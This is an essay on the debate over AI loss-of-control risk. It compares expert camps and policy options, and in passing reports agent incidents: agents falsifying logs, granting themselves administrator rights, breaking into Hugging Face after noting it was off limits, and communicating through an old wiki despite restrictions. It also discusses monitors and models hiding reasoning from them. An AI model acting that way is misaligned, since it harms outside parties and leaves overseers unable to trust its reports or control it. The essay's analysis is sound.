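Experts may disagree about the risk partly because they have different ideas of what AI is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey of 111 AI experts, who tended to see AI either as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all find it useful to acquire resources and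 avoid being switched off. The least worried experts knew the least about such concepts. That could be because learning the arguments makes people worry, or because people who are already worried seek them out.

The *International AI Safety Report* records a disagreement about how likely loss of control is, but doesn't settle it or give a probability of its own. This is unsurprising, since its senior advisers included Hinton and Russell as well as Arvind Narayanan, a leading critic of their view. The report uses evidence published before December 2025, and several of its statements about loss of control were soon out of date.

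| February 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|
| Agents "reliably fail on longer tasks" and lose track of their progress | OpenAI's agents sustained a break-in for days, and models worked for 15 hours or more to solve Zero Energy |
| Behaviour that undermines control appears in rudimentary form in laboratory settings | Agents falsified logs and made themselves administrators of OpenAI's own computers |
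| Models that misbehave usually fail in basic ways, or people detect them | Hugging Face detected the intruders, but OpenAI took a week to learn that they were its agents |
| Models cannot reliably complete key steps needed to copy themselves to new computers | No known incident contradicts this, and in July the models stayed on OpenAI's computers |

The last row matters most for the severe scenarios, because an AI system that cannot move elsewhere depends on computers that its owner can turn off.

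The *Singapore Consensus* of July 2026, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, sets research priorities, and its executive summary gives no probability either. It describes behaviour that undermines control as a major problem for safety testing and an early warning of loss of control. By the end of that month, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had attacked outsiders. The problem therefore extended beyond safety testing, and the description of such behaviour as an early warning looks more accurate than it did.

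### METR's review of Anthropic

METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, from October 2026, is the closest thing to an independent assessment of one company's models. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. METR gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and to the training meant to align the models.

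METR judged the AI safe because its capabilities were still limited, like those of the tiger cub in Hinton's analogy. Such a judgement stops being valid as models improve, which can happen within months, as it did with OpenAI's models on Zero Energy.

METR also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples left out of the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume. The review therefore supports a low estimate of the risk last July but gives little reason to apply that estimate to next July.

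### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known alternative view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool that people can keep control of without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. A normal technology can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet as examples.

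This is mainly a claim about how slowly AI's abilities turn into effects, because companies must first build products, reorganise work and satisfy regulators, though readers often take it as a claim that the abilities are overstated. In their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) also criticise exaggerated claims. In May Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt ran to thousands of lines, that Google had published neither it nor the code, and that nobody had checked whether the agents copied existing software. They still thought the experiment added to the evidence that agents can work alone for very long periods.

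The events of the summer made them revise their position. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, admit to three mistakes:

- They paid too little attention to accidents during development and testing, as opposed to after release.
- They were too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions.
- They underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields, such as hacking, while remaining poor at others.

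The slow spread of technology protects a utility from its own unwise purchases, but not from an attacker's AI agent or one that escapes a test, because neither has to wait for the utility to adopt anything. Kapoor and Narayanan made part of this point themselves in May, when they noted that attackers can skip organisations' slow adoption process.

They argue that their continuity hypothesis has also held up. The hypothesis is that dangerous behaviour appears first in minor incidents, so society has time to respond before a major one. In 2026 the public learned about "rogue" agents while these were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. Agents had also used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions, and had attacked a public software library.

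What happened at OpenAI supports only half of this hypothesis. The warnings came first, in May, but they did not reach the leaders who could have acted on them. A minor incident helps only if someone with the authority and the will to act hears of it. The public reaction since July has been much stronger, which somewhat supports Kapoor and Narayanan's view, but it took an attack on another company to provoke it.

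### Unreliable systems in military hands

Other critics accept that AI could kill many people, but they think it will do so by making mistakes. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf (a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, a US research group) and Sarah Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organisations have replaced long-established safety methods with vague ones of their own. They say talk of an arms race and of speculative existential risks has made it easier to bring AI into military systems that would once have had to meet much stricter standards.

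IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems in civilian industry, shows how strict such standards can be. Under the highest of its four grades, a system that operates only in emergencies, such as an automatic shutdown, may fail at most once in 10,000 times when it is needed. To show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, engineers would need about 30,000 trials that resemble real emergencies, without a single failure. Language models are poor candidates for meeting this standard, since in the nuclear scenarios of Jensen and colleagues a model often gave different advice when asked the same question again.

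In July 2026 the AI Now Institute's *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain with Airwars* (2026) described militaries as handing life-and-death decisions to flawed technology. Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, two prominent critics of language models, made a similar case in the Guardian that autumn. According to Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026), they argued that policymakers worry too much about hypothetical superintelligence and too little about unreliable AI in high-stakes settings.

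The casualties so far support these critics' argument. On July 6, two days before OpenAI's agents got back online, Russia attacked the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia with drones that their operators could no longer control. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) says that developers had trained the drones to find fuel canisters. One miscalculated its path and exploded near people running for shelter, killing Tetiana Bubynets, Oleksiy Svirin and Roman Karpiy. Moffett calls the attack the first reported use of lethal autonomous weapons against civilians. No one is known to have died because of the break-in at Hugging Face, which received far more attention.

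The drone's makers built a weapon that could not be recalled and did not fly accurately enough, and Russia used it in a city. The drone had no aim of its own and did not disobey anyone. Better testing might have saved those three people, but a rule against treating every fuel canister as a target would have done more to protect them.

However, greater reliability would not have stopped OpenAI's agents. Many recognised that Hugging Face was off limits but carried on. If the same agents had been more reliable, they would have made fewer mistakes and probably broken in sooner. Armed forces therefore need systems that do their job accurately and also stop where they should. A test for one of these properties can miss the other.

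The two camps are also closer on weapons than they sound. Amodei, who warns that agents could seize the internet, refused to let the Pentagon use Claude in fully autonomous weapons because frontier models were not reliable enough.

### Who gains from talk of doom

Sam Biddle, a journalist at the Intercept, complains in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (2026) that the industry, politicians and the press are fixated on rogue AI while ignoring the Pentagon. Biddle compares the July break-ins to a guided missile that veers off course after people launch it, and sees no reason to think the software had bad intentions. Biddle argues that the doomsday scenarios remain vague about how a language model could kill everyone, whereas the false report on the Chinese ship showed concretely how a war could start with people in charge throughout.

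The missile comparison is fair to the extent that people at OpenAI set the test, removed the filters and left a route to the internet. It fits less well once the agents began asking each other for permission and noting that a target was out of bounds before going after it, since a stray missile does neither.

Biddle's own example is as vague as the ones he dismisses. He writes that the ship incident could have led to human extinction, but that would have taken a fight, a war and a catastrophic nuclear exchange, none of them certain to follow from a boarding. His headline's complaint that "no one seems to care" is also too strong, because senators had quickly demanded an inquiry.

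Fear of AI can be good for business, because it advertises how powerful a product is and creates demand for protection. Biddle links to a Politico story from September 10 about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pitching utilities on AI defences for the grid. A slowdown that applied to every company could also help whichever one was ahead.

But the same fear also hurts the companies. Senator Bernie Sanders responded to it by proposing a pause on building AI data centres, and Klare reports that the White House and Silicon Valley investors strongly resist such restrictions. They would have less reason to resist if alarm simply made the industry richer. Coxon gave up a job to issue his warning. Even a warning that profits the person giving it can be true, as when a locksmith warns about burglary.

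### Does fear of the future crowd out the present?

If warnings about extinction distract people, those who hear them should care less about the harm AI already does. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this causal claim in a 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance so that they could not choose a convenient analysis afterwards.

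In one experiment, some participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its immediate effects on society or its benefits. All then rated how much various risks concerned them. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as discrimination and disinformation. Participants in every group worried more about the immediate harms than about extinction.

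This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that fear of one risk makes readers less worried about another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same conclusion, but adds that the evidence leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

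The experiments had other limits. Participants read a few headlines, which is very different from hearing about AI doom for weeks, as people did in September 2026. Participants could also worry about every risk at once, but a Senate committee that spends a morning on a superintelligence hearing cannot use that morning for a hearing on targeting software. Finally, the experiments measured what people said about risks, not how they voted or what they demanded of officials.

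### What legislators and funders did

September 2026 was a messy natural experiment. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns on extinction risk, describes a surge of public attention after Coxon's resignation. If such surges draw attention away from present dangers, members of Congress should have lost interest in ordinary military AI.

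They don't seem to have done so. Three senators wrote about the Chinese ship that month, and in October House Democrats asked for a briefing on AI in military operations. Earlier in the year Senator Ruben Gallego had questioned the Pentagon about autonomous weapons, and a Senate panel had approved rules on them. Some members work on both kinds of danger. Ted Lieu, who introduced the kill switch bill, had earlier co-sponsored a bill to keep people in control of nuclear launches.

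The surge did not cause the neglect that critics describe in the Pentagon either, because the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI was already badly short of staff in February, seven months before Coxon resigned. Years of earlier talk about superintelligence might have contributed, but the shortage has simpler explanations, including budgets and an administration that wanted to move faster.

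Letters and bills are weak evidence, though, because writing one takes little of a legislator's time. A proper test would count the hearings, staff hours and money that Congress gave to each kind of danger before and after September, and compare the totals with what one would have expected without the surge, but nobody has published such a count.

The warning seems to have influenced the content of bills, if not their number. Most of the triggers in Lieu's bill describe an AI system that schemes or disobeys, not a chatbot that misreads a ship's cargo. A legislator who started from the misread cargo would have written about sources, checks and the labelling of AI output. This effect is milder than distraction, because lawmakers still paid attention to AI, but the scenario they had in mind determined which failures the law would cover.

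Alarm can also backfire. According to Klare, President Trump called talk of AI's dangers a "hoax" in a September 14 social media post and compared it to warnings about climate change. An official who dismisses warnings of extinction as a hoax may also dismiss warnings about a faulty targeting system. One post can't show how common this reaction is, and the Zurich experiments did not test for it.

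Charitable funding has not obviously shifted away from present harms either. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, then the largest charitable funder of AI safety research, offered about $40 million for technical work. In October 2025 ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, announced Humanity AI, a five-year programme worth $500 million, or an average of $100 million a year, mainly on AI's effects on work, education, democracy and culture. Neither figure is a total for its field, and some of the money may have been planned anyway. But the announcements show that large donors kept funding work on present effects while warnings of extinction were at their most prominent to date.

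### What both sides would do

Many of the measures that would protect a utility or an army have support from both camps, for different reasons.

| Measure | Reason given by those who warn | Reason given by critics |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict and monitor what agents can do | A misaligned agent can do less damage | Known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in |
| Hold companies accountable for their agents | Better methods are useless unless developers adopt them | The companies made the decisions, so they should be liable |
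| Strengthen infrastructure and plan for failures | Prevention will sometimes fail | It protects against many threats without restricting useful tools |
| Test systems before high-stakes use | Tests may reveal unintended aims | Tests may reveal ordinary errors |

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and they make resilience one of their four main research areas. Kapoor and Narayanan hold similar views on existing methods and resilience. They accept that controlling agents will take new research as well as established security practice, and they want standards for how AI companies govern themselves. Nearly everyone in this debate would approve of a water company that separated its networks, kept its manual valves working and limited its agents' permissions.

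### Where the framing changes the policy

The camps disagree about measures that restrict everyone to prevent something that has not happened. Kapoor and Narayanan call a government intervention extraordinary to the extent that it is based on anticipated harm, burdens people not responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal rulemaking process. Each of these features makes an intervention harder to justify.

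By this test, a pause on all frontier development would be extraordinary on the first two counts, but not on the third if Congress passed it as an ordinary law. Lieu's bill is less extraordinary because an order can come only after an incident and applies to the company whose system caused the incident. However, a secretary could issue the order without a judge's approval.

Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that restricting access to powerful models can work for long. Governments could limit the spread of nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make and hide, but the techniques for building AI are widely known, and rivals can catch up within months. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather put the effort into resilience, such as better defences at the places an attacker would strike.

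Someone who fears a near-term takeover has a good reply to this. Industrial controllers stay in service for decades, while AISI's estimates of AI hacking ability were doubling in less than five months. Small water companies can't rebuild their networks at that pace. Even an imperfect restriction could give them more time, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept a version of this argument when they say that testing models before release could give defenders longer to prepare. They also concede that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. The practical disagreement is whether a delay of six months or a year justifies the loss to everyone who would have used the model for something harmless, which depends on whether the utilities use the time to prepare.

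Research funders face a similar choice. If the main problem is that models acquire the wrong aims, they should pay for better training. Kapoor and Narayanan think an extra dollar does more good spent on control, meaning the monitors, permissions and barriers around a model whose aims nobody can verify. They are probably right for the next three years, because a utility can install a barrier now but cannot inspect a model's aims at all. Control's advantage may shrink if models learn to hide their reasoning from the monitors, as many safety researchers expect.

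The framing matters most in the military. An officer who worries only about rogue AI might accept a chatbot that has no access to weapons, with a person approving every target. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, uses the Chinese ship to argue that this arrangement is not enough. An officer who worries about unreliable AI would ask how often the chatbot is wrong, who checks it against the original records, and whether it should propose targets at all. An officer who thinks only about error rates might buy a very accurate agent and never test whether it stops when told to.

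Fear of superintelligence can even speed up the arms race that Khlaaf and West describe. A government that believes the technology will be decisive may decide it must build it before its rivals do, and cut testing to get it sooner. Bengio, Hinton and Russell share that belief but want the rivals to agree to stop.
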